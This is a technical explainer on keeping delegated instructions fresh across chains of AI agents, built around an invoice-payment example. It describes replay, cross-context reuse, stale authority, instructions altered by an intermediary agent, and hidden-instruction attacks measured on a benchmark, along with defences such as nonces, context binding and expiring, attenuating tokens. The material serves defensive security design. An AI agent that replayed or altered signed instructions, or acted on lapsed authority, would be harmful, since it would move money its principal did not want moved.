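# Instruction freshness and expiry when authority is delegated across chains of AI agents

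## What a signature proves and three ways a signed instruction goes wrong

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act as well as write. The model receives a goal in ordinary language, drafts a plan, calls software tools that its operator has connected (such as a database, a mailbox or a payment service), and revises the plan based on what each tool returns. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), this arrangement creates a security problem because many planning steps may lie between a person's request and the action a service is finally asked to take.

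Agents also hand work to other agents, often for mundane reasons. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that long sessions fill this window with old material, which slows responses and raises costs. Claude Code's documentation adds that a subagent can run with fewer tools, more specialised instructions or a cheaper model. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as splitting up a job.

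An agent that receives delegated work needs a reason to act on the message, and a digital signature is a common one. But a signature is evidence about the moment of signing, and the agent acts later, sometimes much later. An instruction is *fresh* if its author issued it for this occasion and it still holds. A signature alone cannot establish either condition.

### Lena's invoice

Suppose Lena, a finance manager, tells a planning agent at 09:00 to pay a supplier's €18,000 invoice "once delivery is confirmed". The planning agent instructs a purchasing agent, which instructs a payment agent that can move money. At 09:40 Lena cancels the instruction.

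Lena is the *principal*, the person whose wishes the agents are meant to carry out. The sequence from Lena to the payment agent is a *delegation chain*. Each step where one agent passes work or authority to the next is a *hop*. The first hop is the planning agent's message to the purchasing agent, and the second is the purchasing agent's message to the payment agent. The text or data passed at a hop is a *handoff*. A *verifier* is a program that checks a signed message before anything is done with it, and in this chain it checks messages before they reach the payment agent.

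An article published by O'Reilly describes nearly the same chain, in which a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Its author, who is developing one of the token protocols the article recommends, would give only the banking agent the power to move money. The banking agent then needs to check only that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. This is a sound way to limit damage, but it leaves the banking agent with no way to detect that the payer has changed their mind.

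### What the signature check establishes

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard for US federal agencies. Each signatory has a pair of keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one that anyone may know. To sign a message, software condenses it into a short digest with a hash function, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier computes the digest again from the received message and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches.

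Provided the private key has stayed secret, a successful test shows the verifier that the key's holder signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. The verifier can also show the result to a third party, so the signatory cannot easily disown the message later. NIST lists electronic funds transfer among the intended uses, so a signed payment order is an ordinary application.

A signatory can write "09:05" into a message and sign it, but Barker (2009) warns in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that this gives no assurance of when it was signed unless the verifier can trust the source of the time. Even a trustworthy time would not settle much in Lena's case, because an order to pay on delivery may properly wait for hours, so its age is not evidence against it.

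In 1990 Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, gave this gap a formal statement. In their logic, a verifier P that knows Q's public key and sees a message X signed with the matching private key may conclude that "Q said X". This means that Q sent X at some time, perhaps long ago, and believed it then. A further rule is necessary to reach the present:

P believes fresh(X), and P believes Q said X  ⟹  P believes Q believes X

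In the technical sense used here, P "believes" X when P is entitled to act as though X is true. The formula fresh(X) means that X has not appeared in any message before the current run of the protocol. Designers usually ensure freshness with a *nonce*, a value used only once, so that the verifier can detect a repeated message. The signature therefore establishes that the signer "said" X, but the verifier needs a freshness check to conclude that the signer "believes" X.

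Even that inference depends on how Burrows and colleagues treat time. They divide it into the past and the present run, and they assume that every belief held in the present stays stable until the run ends. This is harmless when two computers are agreeing on a key, but Lena's run lasts from 09:00 until the money moves, and she changes her mind at 09:40. Freshness in the 1990 sense excludes only messages from earlier runs, so it does not cover an instruction that lapses during the current one.

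### Three ways to pay wrongly

In the first version of the story, Lena never cancels. The goods arrive, and the payment agent correctly pays the supplier €18,000 at 10:00. But somebody has captured the purchasing agent's signed message and sends it again at 15:00. The copy is identical to the original, so its signature is valid and the payment agent pays another €18,000. Presenting a genuine old message as if it were new is called *replay*.

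Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* that cryptographic verification alone cannot detect replayed messages, because their signatures are valid. In their protocol, each agent records the task identifier and step number of every message it accepts, and rejects any later message with the same pair. The agent can eventually delete the record because each task has a deadline, after which the agent would reject any copy as expired.

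In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested the same kind of remedy in a mock healthcare reimbursement that passed through four parties. Their verifier refused all 100 replayed requests because it had already recorded the nonce. The code is deterministic, so the repetitions confirm that it behaves consistently but don't measure a detection rate. An expiry time gives weaker protection if the verifier doesn't also record nonces. *AIP* (2026) states in its threat model for the Agent Identity Protocol, a proposed scheme for signed delegation, that a captured token still works until it expires. Lena's order has to stay valid long enough for a delivery, which gives a thief plenty of time to replay it.

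Now suppose Lena cancels at 09:40, but the planning agent does not pass the cancellation on. The delivery is confirmed at 09:55, and the payment agent pays at 10:00. This is *staleness*, in which an instruction is genuine but its authority or the facts behind it have since changed. The signature is valid, and the nonce is new because the message has arrived only once. An expiry time of noon would not block the payment either, because it is still two hours away.

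Surapani and colleagues describe this same case, an unexpired token whose user has changed the instructions, and call the process "authorization decay". Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the mechanism behind it, in which a delegated agent carries on after its parent agent has changed the plan. Stored approvals create the same hazard. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), trust between OpenClaw agents may depend on cached approvals and earlier exchanges, and without a freshness check an agent can mistake an outdated authorisation for a current one. A better message would not help, because a message written at 09:05 cannot include what happened at 09:40. The verifier has to find that out separately, either by receiving a revocation (a withdrawal of authority before the expiry time) or by asking just before it pays.

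In the last version, Lena does not cancel and still wants what she asked for at 09:00. The planning agent passes on her delivery condition unchanged. The purchasing agent then leaves it out, signing and sending the payment agent a message that says only "Pay the supplier's invoice, €18,000". As a result, the payment agent pays for goods that are still in a warehouse.

This is *intent drift*, a growing difference between what the principal wants and what an agent is acting on. An unheard cancellation also creates such a difference, but in that case Lena changed her mind after the instruction was written. Here the instruction's text changed while she still wanted the same thing. The signature again verifies, because the purchasing agent did write the message. Signatures protect each handoff as it travels between agents, and this change happened inside an agent whose job was to write the next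 one.

Many of these systems normally rewrite instructions in this way. In the design Laws and colleagues study, each agent does part of the job and writes a new task for the next agent. Surapani and colleagues observe that the context may shrink, change or disappear at each hop, so an action can be properly authenticated but no longer connected to the original authorisation.

Deliberate changes to an instruction can also pass verification. In a further test by Donno and colleagues, the hospital's agent, a legitimate member of the chain, raised the maximum reimbursement from €120 to €9,000 and signed a new request with its own key, and every check passed. To do this, the agent also needed a secret that all the parties shared for certifying the authorisation. When the researchers altered the amount without recomputing that certificate, the verifier caught the change. The result is therefore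 evidence against schemes with a shared secret, but it doesn't rule out a design in which the originator's own signature is passed along the whole chain. Such a design could also help Lena, whose terms have to reach the verifier in a form that no intermediary can rewrite, so that the verifier can compare the payment with them.

The remedies do not substitute for one another. The table applies each check by itself to each version of the story.

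| What happens | Signature | Memory of accepted messages | Asking whether Lena has cancelled | Comparison with Lena's original terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy arrives at 15:00 (replay) | passes | **refuses** | passes | passes |
| Payment at 10:00, after the cancellation (staleness) | passes | passes | **refuses** | passes |
| Delivery condition lost at the second hop (intent drift) | passes | passes | passes | **refuses** |

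### Credential, authority, instruction, present wish

Much of the confusion about these failures comes from using "authorised" for four different things. A *credential* is the object a verifier inspects, such as a key or a token. *Authority* is what the credential is supposed to represent; Zhou and Zhang define it as the scope of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. An *instruction* is a request to use some of that authority for a particular purpose. The principal's *present wish* is what Lena wants when the money moves.

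A credential can permit more than the user authorised. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a token for sending mail. The mail service then correctly validates the token and delivers the summary to Bob. For the same reason, *Artificial Id* (2026), which concerns agents that act under standing instructions, does not treat possession of a user's credential as enough evidence that the user authorised a particular action. One must also check which agent began the action and which part of the delegation covered it.

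A payment agent normally has authority to make payments but no instruction to make one. Lena's company may let its agent pay any approved supplier up to €25,000 at any time, but that permission gives the agent no reason to pay any particular supplier.

Instruction and wish are the hardest pair to separate, because an instruction is supposed to express the principal's wish. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record, revocable by the principal, of what the principal authorised, and notes that what the principal meant may differ from what the agent understood. Any such difference carries over into the agent's later behaviour. So an instruction can fail to match the wish from the start, or match it at 09:00 and no longer match it by 09:40.

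The payment at 10:00 has the first three but not the fourth. The payment agent's credential is genuine and unexpired. Its authority covers the payment, because €18,000 is under the limit, the supplier is on the approved list and nobody has changed either rule. The instruction is authentic, unaltered and unused, and its condition has been met, but Lena does not want the invoice paid.

A verifier can test the first three against documents and records, but it cannot test the fourth directly. The best substitute is the last thing Lena put on record in a place where the verifier will look. If she changes her mind and tells nobody, no mechanism can stop the payment.

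### Why agents make an old problem harder

Computer security dealt with stale and repeated messages long before language models. Kerberos, one of the protocols that Burrows and colleagues analysed in 1990, already used timestamps and lifetimes. These solutions are harder to apply to agents, first because agents' tasks take so long. Tomašev and colleagues include processes lasting days or weeks among the tasks that people and agents may delegate, and the longer a task runs, the less reasonable it is to assume that the principal's wishes have not changed.

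Handoffs in natural language are a second difficulty. A conventional program passes on the fields its programmer specified, but agents compose their handoffs as they go and can leave out an amount or a condition. The next agent may not object, because "Pay the invoice" looks like a normal request to a payment agent even when a condition is missing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models comply with a request unless it triggers a hard violation, so in a long chain each agent may act as an "unthinking router" and small misreadings may spread quickly downstream.

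Automatic retries can also go wrong. Suppose the payment service stops responding just after the payment agent submits the €18,000. The money may or may not have been sent. Ordinary software repeats the request under the same identifier, so a service that tracks identifiers will detect the duplicate. An agent may instead reconsider and change the details, split the request or switch to another tool, as Zhou and Zhang point out. The second attempt then shares no identifier with the first.

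*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this wider problem "semantic replay", meaning that a system uses an authorisation beyond its limit even though each token may be new. A list of used tokens catches only tokens that are reused. If the payment agent sends two transfers of €9,000 after the timeout, each with a fresh nonce and a valid signature, the supplier may end up with €36,000 in total without anyone having stolen a message.

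## Detecting replayed instructions

The classic case of replay involves a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 to let two computers agree on a secret key with the help of a trusted server. Denning and Sacco (1981) showed in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* that an attacker who had learned an old key could bring it back into use, and they proposed timestamps to prevent this.

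### How an old key came back

A and B each share a long-term secret key with the server, written Kas and Kbs. The server makes a new key, Kab, for each conversation. Young's *Attacks on Needham-Schroeder*, a university lecture, sets out the five messages:

1. A tells the server that it wants to talk to B, and includes a nonce.
2. The server replies to A, encrypting everything under Kas. The reply contains A's nonce, B's name, the new key Kab and a sealed packet for B, which holds Kab and A's name encrypted under Kbs.
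3. A forwards the sealed packet to B.
4. B sends A a nonce of its own, encrypted under Kab.
5. A subtracts one from B's nonce and returns the result, also encrypted under Kab.

The server's reply includes A's nonce, so A can tell that the server has just made Kab. The third message contains only a key and A's name, so B cannot distinguish a new message from a copy made last year.

Suppose an attacker recorded last year's third message and has since worked out the key inside it. The attacker sends the recording to B, who decrypts it and replies with a nonce encrypted under the old key. The attacker decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and sends it back. B then mistakes the attacker for A, even though nobody has broken either long-term key. *Attacking authentication protocols* uses this case as its standard example of a "freshness attack", and *Authentication Revisited* summarises the criticism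 that an enemy could "pretend indefinitely" to have started the conversation.

B issued its own nonce, and the attacker answered it correctly. But the answer proves only that the other party has Kab now, so B still can't tell whether Kab is a year old.

In Denning and Sacco's version, the server adds a timestamp, T, to the sealed packet so that B can refuse a key that is too old. This also removes the need for the last two messages. Without them, however, B can accept the same message more than once while T is still recent. A protocol catalogue from LSV, a French computer science laboratory, records an attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1997, in which the attacker resends the third message immediately and B opens a second session.

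### Timestamps, nonces, counters and challenges

A verifier that relies on **timestamps** stores nothing. It compares the time signed into the message with its own clock and refuses messages older than a set limit. This works only if the sender's and verifier's clocks roughly agree and nobody can tamper with either. Anyone who can set the verifier's clock back an hour can make hour-old messages acceptable again. Even with perfect clocks, the verifier accepts an immediate copy like Lowe's, because it is still within the age limit.

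With **nonces**, the verifier stores every nonce it has accepted and refuses repeats. This needs no clock, but without one the verifier can never safely delete a stored nonce. It also needs a single shared record. If a company runs two verifiers with separate stores, a thief can send the same message to each, and both can accept it. The verifier must also look up and record each nonce in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of a message that arrive together may both pass before either is recorded. If a crash wipes the store, every old message becomes usable again unless some other check rules it out.

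**Sequence counters** need less storage. The sender numbers its messages, and the verifier stores only the highest number it has accepted from that sender. If that number is 41, the verifier refuses any message numbered 41 or lower. The method assumes that messages arrive in order and that each sender keeps exactly one counter, but agents easily break both assumptions. If an operator runs several copies of the purchasing agent under one key, message 42 from a slow copy may arrive after message 43 from a fast one, and the verifier will refuse it. If the operator restores an agent from a backup, its counter returns to an earlier number, and the verifier refuses its genuine messages.

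*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, discusses counters that help to detect copied keys. Bu advises against refusing service because of such a counter unless the protocol has reliable rules for ordering, resets, synchronisation and failure. Counters also don't measure delay, so an attacker who intercepts message 42 can deliver it hours later if no higher-numbered message has arrived in the meantime.

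In **challenge-response**, the verifier sends an unpredictable value and the sender must return it, signed together with the request. The verifier stores only unanswered challenges, and the two clocks need not agree. The abstract of *A key distribution protocol using event markers* describes a replacement for the Needham-Schroeder protocol in which the parties likewise need no "absolute sense of time". A challenge requires an extra exchange of messages, and the sender must be online for it. The answer also protects only what it covers, as B's failed challenge showed.

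A delegation chain adds another difficulty because the payment agent sends its challenge to the purchasing agent, not to Lena. The purchasing agent can sign a valid answer without anyone asking her.

### How many nonces to keep

A timestamp lets the verifier delete old nonces, as task deadlines do in the protocol of Laws and colleagues, so designers often combine the two. Let t be the time signed into the message and *now* the reading of the verifier's clock. W is the greatest age the verifier allows, and e is the furthest that a sender's clock may run ahead of the verifier's. The verifier accepts a message only if

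−e ≤ now − t ≤ W, and the nonce is not in the store.

The left-hand limit allows for senders with fast clocks, whose messages seem to come from the future. A slow clock makes a message look older than it is, so W must allow for that too.

The earliest moment at which the verifier can accept a message is now = t − e, and a copy would pass the time check until now = t + W. The verifier must therefore keep the nonce for up to W + e seconds. At r messages a second, the largest number of nonces it holds at once is

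r × (W + e) = 200 × (300 + 30) = 66,000

for 200 messages a second, a 300-second window and 30 seconds of clock error. If the verifier instead deleted each nonce 300 seconds after it arrived, a message from a clock 30 seconds fast would become replayable for its last 30 seconds.

A server can easily store 66,000 short values, but choosing W is harder. Lena's order has to wait for a delivery, perhaps all day, so a verifier using a five-minute window would refuse it. Raising W to 24 hours increases the store to about 17.3 million nonces, by the same formula, and gives a thief all day to exploit any fault in the store. It is better to apply the short window to the purchasing agent's request to pay, which the agent signs only once the goods have arrived. Lena's order then needs a separate identifier, which the verifier marks as spent when the payment goes through.

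### A valid message in the wrong place

Suppose Lena's company has a subsidiary with its own payment agent, verifier and nonce store. The purchasing agent signs "Pay invoice 4471, €18,000" and sends it to the parent company's payment agent, which pays. Somebody then sends a copy to the subsidiary's agent. The signature is valid, the timestamp is two minutes old and the subsidiary's store has no record of the nonce, so the subsidiary pays the invoice again.

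The Denning-Sacco attack has a similar structure. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* classifies it as "run external", meaning the attacker takes part of a message from one run of the protocol and uses it in another. The usual defence is *context binding*, in which the signed text names the situation it is for and the verifier refuses to act on it in any other.

Naming the recipient would have stopped the subsidiary's payment. Naming the task prevents a thief from using one order's confirmation to release the money for another. The message should also name the action, so that a request to reserve €18,000 cannot pass as a request to pay it. The verifier has to compare these signed details with facts it can establish itself, such as its own identity and the operation the sender has actually requested. If it took those facts from unsigned fields in the same request, a thief could fill them in to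 match.

### The eBay study of AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, applies these ideas to shopping by replacing the buyer's click with signed authorisations called mandates. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) argued that AP2 did not require verifiers to refuse a mandate that had already been used, and did not strictly tie a mandate to the intended merchant when it was used.

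They list four threats. *Same-context replay* is the repeated submission of a mandate to the merchant it was meant for. An agent that retries too readily can cause this without any attacker. In *cross-context replay*, someone takes a mandate for one task or merchant and uses it for another. *Context leakage* exposes the contents of mandates through excessive logging or data sharing. *Observability-based replay* uses whole mandates copied from the logs and traces that engineers keep for debugging. Encrypting the connection does not keep mandates out of logs, because a program may log a message after decrypting it.

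The eBay team's verifier sits between the agents and the merchant, and works as follows:

1. It extracts the mandate from the request.
2. It checks the signature, then refuses the mandate if its timestamp is older than a set limit, for which the paper suggests 60 seconds.
3. It computes a hash of the request's actual context, including the merchant, and compares it with the hash signed into the mandate. It refuses the request if they differ.
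4. It tries to write the mandate's nonce into a shared store, using a single operation that succeeds only if the nonce is not already there. If the write fails, it refuses the request as a replay.
5. It passes the request on to the merchant.

Checking the context before storing the nonce is sensible because it stops a thief from using up a genuine mandate by sending it to the wrong merchant. But the nonce is also stored before the merchant has done anything. If the merchant's server crashes at that point, the verifier will reject a legitimate retry even though no money has moved. Some agent frameworks make such retries automatically after a failure.

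The paper defines the context hash as SHA-256(task ∥ agent ∥ merchant ∥ scope), where ∥ joins pieces of text end to end. If the identifiers vary in length, task "12" with agent "3" produces the same text, and therefore the same hash, as task "1" with agent "23". An implementer has to add separators or use fixed-length identifiers. Bu asks protocol authors to specify the exact input to any such hash for reviewers.

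To test the design, Lan and colleagues simulated three attacks: same-context replay, cross-context replay and redirecting a request to another context. They compared the design with a verifier they had built themselves, which checked only signatures and expiry. That verifier intercepted none of the attacks, while the full design intercepted all of them and refused no legitimate requests. They also tried each new check by itself. The nonce store stopped only same-context replay, and context binding stopped only the other two attacks. A nonce store can't catch a stolen mandate that reaches the wrong merchant before the right one, because the mandate's nonce is still unused.

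Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second. The paper's breakdown totals 3.72 milliseconds: 2.51 for the signature, 1.01 for the nonce store and 0.20 for the context hash. The nonce and context checks would therefore add only about 1.2 milliseconds to a system that already checks signatures. However, the paper does not describe its hardware. If signature checks are limited by processor speed, 10,000 a second at 2.5 milliseconds each would occupy 25 processor cores, so these timings are better evidence of delay per request than of one machine's capacity.

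The 0% and 100% scores are less informative than they look. Lan and colleagues removed two checks from the baseline and then tested it with attacks that only those checks could stop, so it was bound to fail. They attribute the perfect score to deterministic logic. The simulation does support the conclusions that the code worked when many requests arrived at once and that neither check makes the other unnecessary. It can't show that real AP2 merchants would pay twice, since a merchant or bank may already have its own way of detecting duplicates.

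It also missed a fault in the design. The verifier keeps each nonce for 60 seconds after first use but accepts a mandate until 60 seconds after its timestamp. If the verifier's clock is five seconds slow, a mandate used immediately after signing can be replayed for five seconds after its nonce is deleted. The paper suggests tolerating about five seconds of clock error, which would widen this gap unless the verifier also kept nonces for longer.

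The storage estimate is too low for a similar reason. The store levelled off at about 12 megabytes, which the paper cites as evidence that its size depends on peak concurrency. But each test lasted only ten seconds, so the store never held more than 100,000 nonces. At the same rate, a full 60-second window would hold 600,000, or roughly 72 megabytes. That is still manageable, but well above the "several megabytes" in the paper.

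### What AP2 now requires

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Mandate* that the eBay team examined version 0.1 of AP2. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, adds defences against replay and closes much of the context gap.

Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant signs a description of the purchase, called the checkout. The payment mandate must contain a hash of that checkout, along with the payee and the amount, so it will not verify against a different purchase. If the buyer will be away, the buyer signs an "open" mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price, and names the agent's public key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase. A thief who steals the open mandate can't sign a closed mandate without the agent's private key.

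AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* only partly closes the single-use gap. It forbids a shopping agent to present another open mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous one. But payment processors and card networks "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which means they are not required to. The main duty falls on the shopping agent, although AP2 elsewhere tells implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests that ordinary code outside the language model should check each closed mandate before signing it. That would stop a manipulated model from signing twice, but not a dishonest operator who controls the code.

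The examples in the documentation include a nonce and an intended recipient, but creation and expiry times are optional in closed mandates. AP2's list of checks for merchants has no step for recording a mandate as used. For checking the chain of signatures, it refers implementers to a separate draft standard, which may contain further requirements. A processor that checks the checkout hash can recognise a second payment for the same purchase.

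Aviv and colleagues still include replay among their 48 threats to version 0.2. They score it 6.3 out of 10 when a single agent does the shopping and 6.7 when several do, because several agents can present the same authorisation at once. Both scores are just below their "high" band, which starts at 7. They also list stale reuse, in which a receipt lets a payment settle after the mandate behind it has lapsed. No replay check addresses the separate problem that a valid AP2 signature may not reflect what the buyer wanted.

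AP2 would be of limited use to Lena's chain in any case, because its current scope excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another. The handoffs between her agents would need some other protocol.

### What A2A signs

One candidate is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), also from Google, which lets agents built by different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its address, abilities and the kinds of login it accepts. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A 1.0, the first stable specification, introduced signed cards in March 2026.

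Sections 8.4.1 to 8.4.3 of that specification contain the signing rules, which the Agentic AI Foundation also explains. The publisher first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, so that two copies with the same content produce the same hash. It then signs the result. The signature identifies the key a client needs to check it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that a card "may" have a signature and that clients "should" verify one if present. Signing is therefore optional, and Aviv and colleagues go too far in calling Agent Cards "unsigned by spec".

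The signature covers the card, not the messages that follow. If the purchasing agent checks the payment agent's card, it can be confident that nobody has swapped in a false address, but the instruction to pay €18,000 is still unsigned. An encrypted connection protects the instruction only in transit. Aviv and colleagues list the lack of a signature showing the sender's role as a separate threat, because an attacker could forge status replies and other messages. Anyone who wants signed instructions with nonces over A2A has to add them, as Donno and colleagues did in their reimbursement test.

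Agent cards can also go stale. AG2's *Card signing*, the documentation for a framework that supports A2A, cites as an advantage that signatures remain valid after cards are stored or passed through a registry. But a card with an outdated address may also verify, so the client needs a separate rule for withdrawn cards and keys.

### The first use of a cancelled instruction

Suppose the payment agent in the earlier example has every defence described so far, but the cancellation still never gets past the planning agent. The purchasing agent signs its request at 09:56, and the verifier checks it at 10:00, inside the five-minute window. The request has a new nonce, a sequence number one higher than the last, and the right task, recipient and action. The purchasing agent also answers a challenge correctly. Every check passes, so the verifier lets the payment through despite the cancellation.

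The checks all worked as designed. Each compares the message with earlier messages, a clock or its context, and Lena's cancellation doesn't appear in any of these. Shortening the time window wouldn't help, because the purchasing agent can always sign a new request.

Bu distinguishes "wire freshness", which means that nobody has replayed the message from another exchange, from "status freshness", which means that the authority behind it is still current. Nonces and challenges provide only wire freshness. For status freshness, Bu lists other evidence, including a limited validity period and a check on whether someone has withdrawn the authority.

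## Tokens that expire and narrow at each hop

A limited validity period, which Bu lists as evidence of status freshness, ends an agent's authority without any message from Lena. If the purchasing agent's authority had expired at 09:50, the verifier would have refused the request at 10:00, even though it never received the cancellation.

Engineers usually attach such a deadline to a *capability token*, a signed object that lets its holder perform named actions within stated limits. An agent that delegates work can derive a new token from its own. The new token may narrow the original's authority but never widen it, a rule called *attenuation*. For example, the planning agent could take a token for paying any approved supplier up to €25,000 and derive one for paying a single €18,000 invoice before noon.

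### How macaroons accept new limits

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The token relies on HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a text. Nobody can compute the result without the key, or work back from the result to the key.

Suppose the payment service makes a macaroon for Lena's planning agent. The service has a secret root key, K, and the paper calls each limit a *caveat*:

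s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ €18,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 12:00")

Each result becomes the key for the next line. The planning agent receives the identifier, the two caveats and s₂, but not K, s₀ or s₁. To give the purchasing agent less time, it adds a caveat of its own:

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 10:30")

It then passes on the identifier, all three caveats and s₃. To remove the 10:30 limit, the purchasing agent would need s₂, which it can't recover from s₃. Removing the limit on the amount would require s₀, which never left the payment service.

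When a request arrives with the macaroon, the payment service recomputes the chain from K. If the last value matches, it tests every caveat against the request and its own clock, and all of them must hold. The purchasing agent can add "time < 15:00", but the macaroon will still stop working at 10:30. Madden (2024) likewise says that the earliest expiry time applies when macaroons are used with OAuth, the standard through which people let applications act on their accounts.

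The 10:30 limit restrains only later holders, because the planning agent still has s₂ and can always make another macaroon without the limit. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it unless a caveat prevents this. Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K could forge one with no limits, so only the payment service can check it.

Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation to be the *third-party caveat*, which requires proof from another service. The payment macaroon could require proof from the company's order system that Lena's order still stands. The purchasing agent would fetch this proof, a small macaroon that might last only seconds, and present it with the payment macaroon. The paper suggests using such a caveat in place of a fixed validity period. Lena's order could then wait all day for a delivery, and the proof that it still stands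 would never be more than a minute old.

### Chains of public-key signatures

Public-key signatures let other parties check a chain. The issuer signs a root token that contains the first holder's public key. To delegate, the holder writes a child token containing the next agent's public key and signs it with its own private key. A verifier that knows the issuer's public key can follow the signatures to the requesting agent without sharing a secret or using the network.

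Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a format of this kind to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. The last agent in the chain signs a statement for every call, naming the tool and its arguments, so a thief needs the agent's private key as well as the token. Niyikiza considers this necessary because agents' tokens pass through model contexts, tool results and messages that other components can read.

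Each child token also contains a hash of its parent. Suppose the purchasing agent holds similar tokens from Lena and a colleague, and Lena withdraws hers. Without the hash, someone could take a child of Lena's token and present it as a child of the colleague's.

In a public-key chain, the verifier has to compare every child token with its parent, a check that macaroons don't need. Holders of a macaroon can only add caveats, so a later holder cannot widen its authority. A child token in Niyikiza's format has its own complete list of permissions, and a dishonest agent could include permissions that the parent lacks.

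Under the draft's rules, if the parent allows payments up to €25,000, the child may allow exactly €18,000 or anything up to €20,000, but not €30,000. If the parent lists three suppliers, the child may list two of them. If the parent restricts both the supplier and the amount, the child must restrict both. The verifier rejects any combination that the rules don't cover.

These comparisons work on numbers and lists, so they can't handle Lena's condition, "once delivery is confirmed." Attenuation will preserve that condition only if somebody turns it into something the payment tool requires, such as a delivery receipt number.

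### Verification in AGENTCAP

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds and tests a public-key chain for language-model agents. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token, and a gateway checks the token before any tool runs. Each token names an agent, an action, a resource, a session and a declared purpose. It also has an expiry time and a *budget*, the number of calls it allows.

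Let b be the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, with a prime marking the child's values. The child must keep its parent's action and resource, and satisfy

b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d.

The gateway verifies the chain from the last token to the first:

1. It checks the delegating agent's signature on the token that the calling agent has presented.
2. It compares the token's limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits, taken at the time of delegation.
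3. It checks whether anyone has revoked the token.
4. It moves to the parent and repeats these checks until it reaches the token that the policy engine issued.
5. It checks that token's signature against the policy engine's public key.

Every token must pass verification at the time of the call, and the gateway never relies on an earlier result. Verifying a chain three levels deep took a median of 151.4 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond.

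AGENTCAP's rule is stricter than a macaroon's in one respect, but less useful when an agent needs to delegate a narrower task. The action and resource can't change, so the planning agent can't narrow "pay approved suppliers" to "pay invoice 4471" when it delegates. Whoever writes the policy has to define the narrower permission beforehand.

In controlled tests, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to extend delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Another test compared AGENTCAP with a system that limited only token lifetime and number of calls. AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls, but the simpler system allowed eight calls before reaching its call limit. An expiry time can stop an agent from acting too late, but it doesn't distinguish harmful calls from legitimate ones made before the token expires.

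Suresh and Gao also tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, web pages and other data to redirect an agent. With GPT-5.4, the share of successful attacks fell from 33.23% to zero, while the share of user tasks completed under attack barely changed, from 75.68% to 75.04%. Without attacks, completion fell by 7.2 percentage points. These results are weak evidence about expiry and attenuation because the runs used all of AGENTCAP's checks together, including its check on where sensitive arguments came from.

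One of the paper's example policies gives a token for sending money a lifetime of 30 seconds and a limit of one call. The payment agent would have to request such a token once the goods arrived, and the policy engine would have to check then whether Lena had cancelled, because a new token can still be based on outdated information.

### How an expiry time travels down the chain

Suppose a chain has four agents, and each issues a 15-minute token to the next regardless of when the token it received expires. The first agent issues its token at 09:00. The second waits until just before 09:15, the third until just before 09:30 and the fourth until just before 09:45. The last token expires just before 10:00, so authority lasts almost an hour even though each token is valid for only 15 minutes. In general, n agents can stretch a token lifetime L to almost n × L.

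Lena cancels at 09:40, while the third token is still valid. The fourth agent can still issue its token a few minutes later, and a payment at 09:55 will pass the expiry check. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since a programmer who wants to give each agent plenty of time could easily build such a system by accident.

The remedy is to make every child expire no later than its parent. With iat for the time of issue, exp for the expiry time and M for the longest lifetime the verifier allows, Niyikiza's conditions include:

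exp(child) ≤ exp(parent)

iat(child) ≥ iat(parent)

exp(child) ≤ iat(child) + M

The first condition would have ended the whole chain at 09:15. The third would not have helped by itself, because every token in the example stays within a 15-minute maximum. Niyikiza recommends that M be no more than 90 days and advises much shorter lifetimes in practice. The draft also allows for clocks that run up to 30 seconds fast.

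*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gets the same protection by calculating authority along the whole chain. An agent may do only what every set of permissions in its chain allows, and an expired permission allows nothing. If the planning agent's permission to pay has expired, the payment agent can't pay either, even if its own token hasn't expired.

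Inherited deadlines leave the last agent with the least time. If the planning agent uses 12 of its 15 minutes, the purchasing agent has at most three, and the payment agent gets whatever is left of those. A company with long chains will be tempted to make the first token last much longer than the first agent needs.

### What OAuth records about earlier agents

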